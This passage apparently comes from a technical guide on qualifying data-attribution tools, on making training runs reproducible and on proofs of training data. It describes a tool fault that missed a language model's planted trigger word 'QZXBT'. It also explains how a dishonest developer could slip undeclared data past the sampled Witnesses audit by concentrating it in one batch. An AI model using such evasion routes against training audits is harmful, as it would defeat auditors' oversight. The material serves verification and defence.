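The 61508 Association also suggests using diverse tools for the same purpose. Pothon warns in *Dissimilar tools* that certification authorities may disagree about whether two separately developed tools can replace a qualified one. Two attribution packages may also use the same library to calculate gradients, in which case an error in the library would affect both.

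The test cases should include faults that the team plants deliberately. The team could remove the boxes from ten night pictures in a copy of the dataset, retrain, and check that the tool ranks those ten highly for missed signs at night. Another case could spread one fault over many near-identical pictures. A third could damage the network's input layer but not the data, to check that the team's procedure doesn't attribute the fault to whichever pictures rank first. For each test, the team records in the file the tool version, the expected and actual results, and the reason for any failure.

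If the tool needs TQL-4, the script that plants the faults may need qualification too. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1009* says this applies to software used to develop or verify a tool at TQL-1 to TQL-4 when nobody verifies that software's output.

### A fault that such tests should catch

An early version of the BehaviorTrace software had a fault of this kind. It recorded only the first 65,536 parameters of the language model, and the model's parameter list began with a row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. According to Nautiyal, the record therefore covered only about 43 tokens, and the trigger word "QZXBT" was not among them.

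Checking the file size would not have revealed the fault, because the faulty and corrected versions produce records of the same length. The corrected software adds each entry of the gradient, with a plus or minus sign, to one of 65,536 totals, and its record consists of those totals.

A tester could have found the fault by changing one randomly chosen entry in the gradient and checking whether the stored record changed. The faulty version covered about 0.004% of the model's 1.5 billion parameters, so a single trial would almost certainly have exposed the fault. A planted cause would also have exposed it, unless the planted word happened to be one of the 43 tokens, which is a good reason to plant several causes of different kinds.

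Version control shows which version of the tool the test results apply to. The 61508 Association expects the record for each baseline to identify the tool, its version, and the options and scripts the team used. Old evidence can partly support a new version, but a team shouldn't assume that a complex tool such as a compiler has gained no new faults. The Association suggests rebuilding an earlier version of the program with the new compiler and comparing the test results. Similarly, an attribution team could rescore an old network whenever it updates the tool or a library, and compare the new scores with the old ones.

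### The records behind a link

Both tools also have to be deterministic. The FAA's 2003 guidance required any tool that generates the final executable to give exactly the same output for the same input. Other tools' output could vary if the team showed that every possible output was correct. The FAA later deleted that chapter of the guidance, but DO-330 still has a determinism rule. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020) lists the means of ensuring determinism among the considerations the plan should cover, even at TQL-5.

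Under the strict reading, training software would have to reproduce the same weights bit for bit. The requirement for attribution software could be looser. For example, TRAK's scores vary with the random matrix that reduces the dimension of the gradients, and a team could either record that matrix's seed or show that the variation doesn't matter.

To repeat a training run, a team needs at least these records:

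| Record | Why the link depends on it |
|---|---|
| A copy and a hash of every dataset version, including rollouts | The hash reveals any change, and the copy lets a reviewer read the example |
| The order of the examples and their division into batches | The same examples in a different order produce a different network |
| Every random seed | Seeds determine the starting weights and any random changes to the pictures |
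| Checkpoints with the optimizer state | AdamW's running averages affect the next step, so the weights alone are not enough to resume |
| Versions of the code, libraries and drivers, with their settings | An update can change how the software rounds or orders its calculations |
| The model and number of processors | A different arrangement can add the same numbers in a different order |

A hash cannot replace the copy, because it can confirm that a given text is the original but cannot be used to recover that text. This is why Nautiyal had to score newly generated responses.

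Saving the full state after every step is rarely practical. With 32-bit numbers, the weights and AdamW's two running averages take 12 bytes per parameter. For the 86-million-parameter model in *MathaMAGICal*, that is about 1 GB per step, or 31 TB over 30,518 steps. Teams therefore save occasional checkpoints and recompute the steps between them, which works only if the recomputed steps match the originals.

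### Why exact repetition is difficult

Because computers round, the order of additions can change a sum. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0. If the subtraction comes first, the answer is 1. A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of small units and may combine their results in the order they finish. Some libraries also time several versions of a calculation and use the fastest, so the choice can change when the machine is busy.

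The differences are tiny at first, but each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. The gradient growth that made MAGIC's scores overflow in *MathaMAGICal* also means the final loss was extremely sensitive to small changes early in the run. A rounding difference in the first few steps could therefore lead to a noticeably different network.

A training run can be repeated exactly under controlled conditions. *MathaMAGICal* repeated the whole run of the 86-million-parameter model with bit-identical results, changing only the attribution calculation. A team training a network as small as the runway classifier could do the same by fixing the hardware, choosing deterministic settings, and comparing the hashes of two finished networks. Large runs on many processors are harder to repeat. Recent work avoids much of the difficulty by repeating individual steps, each from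 a recorded state, so rounding differences don't build up from one step to the next.

### Proofs of training data

Training records help an assessor only if they are true, and a developer could train on undeclared data and then submit a log that omits it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the proof of training data, a procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier that certain data produced a given set of weights.

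Two proposed checks work with most ways of training large models. In the first, the developer commits to a random seed in a way the verifier can confirm, which prevents the developer from searching for a seed that produces a convenient result. In the second, the verifier tests whether the model at a checkpoint fits the declared recent data unusually well, since models tend to overfit temporarily to examples they have just seen. In experiments, these checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including all known attacks from earlier work on proving that training took place.

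The overfitting test is better at confirming that a model trained on the declared data than at ruling out other data. A model can show every expected sign of training on the declared examples and still have trained on others. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found that Choi and colleagues' method could not reliably detect such additions.

Zero-knowledge proofs offer a much stronger guarantee because they show mathematically that a computation took place as claimed. They do this without revealing its inputs, so a developer could keep its data private. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) combines such proofs with a commitment to the data made before fine-tuning starts. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer proves that training on a committed dataset produced the committed weights. Auditors can then request the result of a calculation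 on the hidden data, such as a count of documents from one source.

According to the same survey, training is much harder to prove than a single use of a model because it is long, often random, and depends on everything that came before. Liu and Sharma cite a time of just under a second per update for a network with 10 million parameters, which they consider too slow for practical use. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that zero-knowledge verification is possible even for frontier models. *OVIG* (2026) proposes verification based on gradient signals.

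Liu and Sharma's own system, Witnesses, gives up some certainty for speed. At every training step, it records a hash of the data batch and short fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before and after the update. Each record depends on the one before, so nobody can alter an old record without breaking the chain. The system also reruns a random sample of steps, about 1% in the experiments, and checks that the declared data and update rule produce the recorded result.

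If undeclared data affected *k* steps, and the system checked each step with a probability of 1%, the chance of repeating at least one of them would be

1 − 0.99ᵏ

The chance of detection is about 92% for an attack spread over 250 steps and more than 99% for 500, but only 1% for a single step. Liu and Sharma spread their test attacks evenly over training and detected those large enough to matter almost every time. An attacker who packed the same documents into one batch would have a better chance of escaping detection, although a single step might have little effect on the model. Checking more steps would raise the chance of detection but slow training.

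The experiments covered models with 100 million to two billion parameters. For the largest, Witnesses increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. A verifier can check the finished record on one ordinary processor core without repeating the training. This works only if the developer runs the system from the start of training and gives the verifier the initial state.

The fast version of the system also depends on a security assumption. Liu and Sharma allow for a dishonest developer who controls the training code, data and storage, but they assume that this developer can't forge or modify the behavior of the deliberately obscured program that signs the records. An assessor who relied on the records would have to examine this assumption, much as they would examine any other tool whose error could hide a fault.

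An assessor can use witnesses to check whether a particular example was in the training data (an inclusion check) or absent from it (an exclusion check). Some attribution methods give high scores to photographs that the network was never trained on, and an inclusion check would expose those false links. If a team claims that a fault disappeared after it retrained the network without 14 suspect photographs, the assessor could run an exclusion check on the record of the second run to confirm that the team left them out. The assessor would not need to retrain the network again.

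A proof of training data does not show that the labels are correct, that anyone had a good reason to include an example, or that the example caused a particular behavior. If the team started from another company's pretrained model, the proof covers only the training that came afterward. In reinforcement learning, proving that the model trained on a rollout would not by itself prove that an earlier version of the model generated it.
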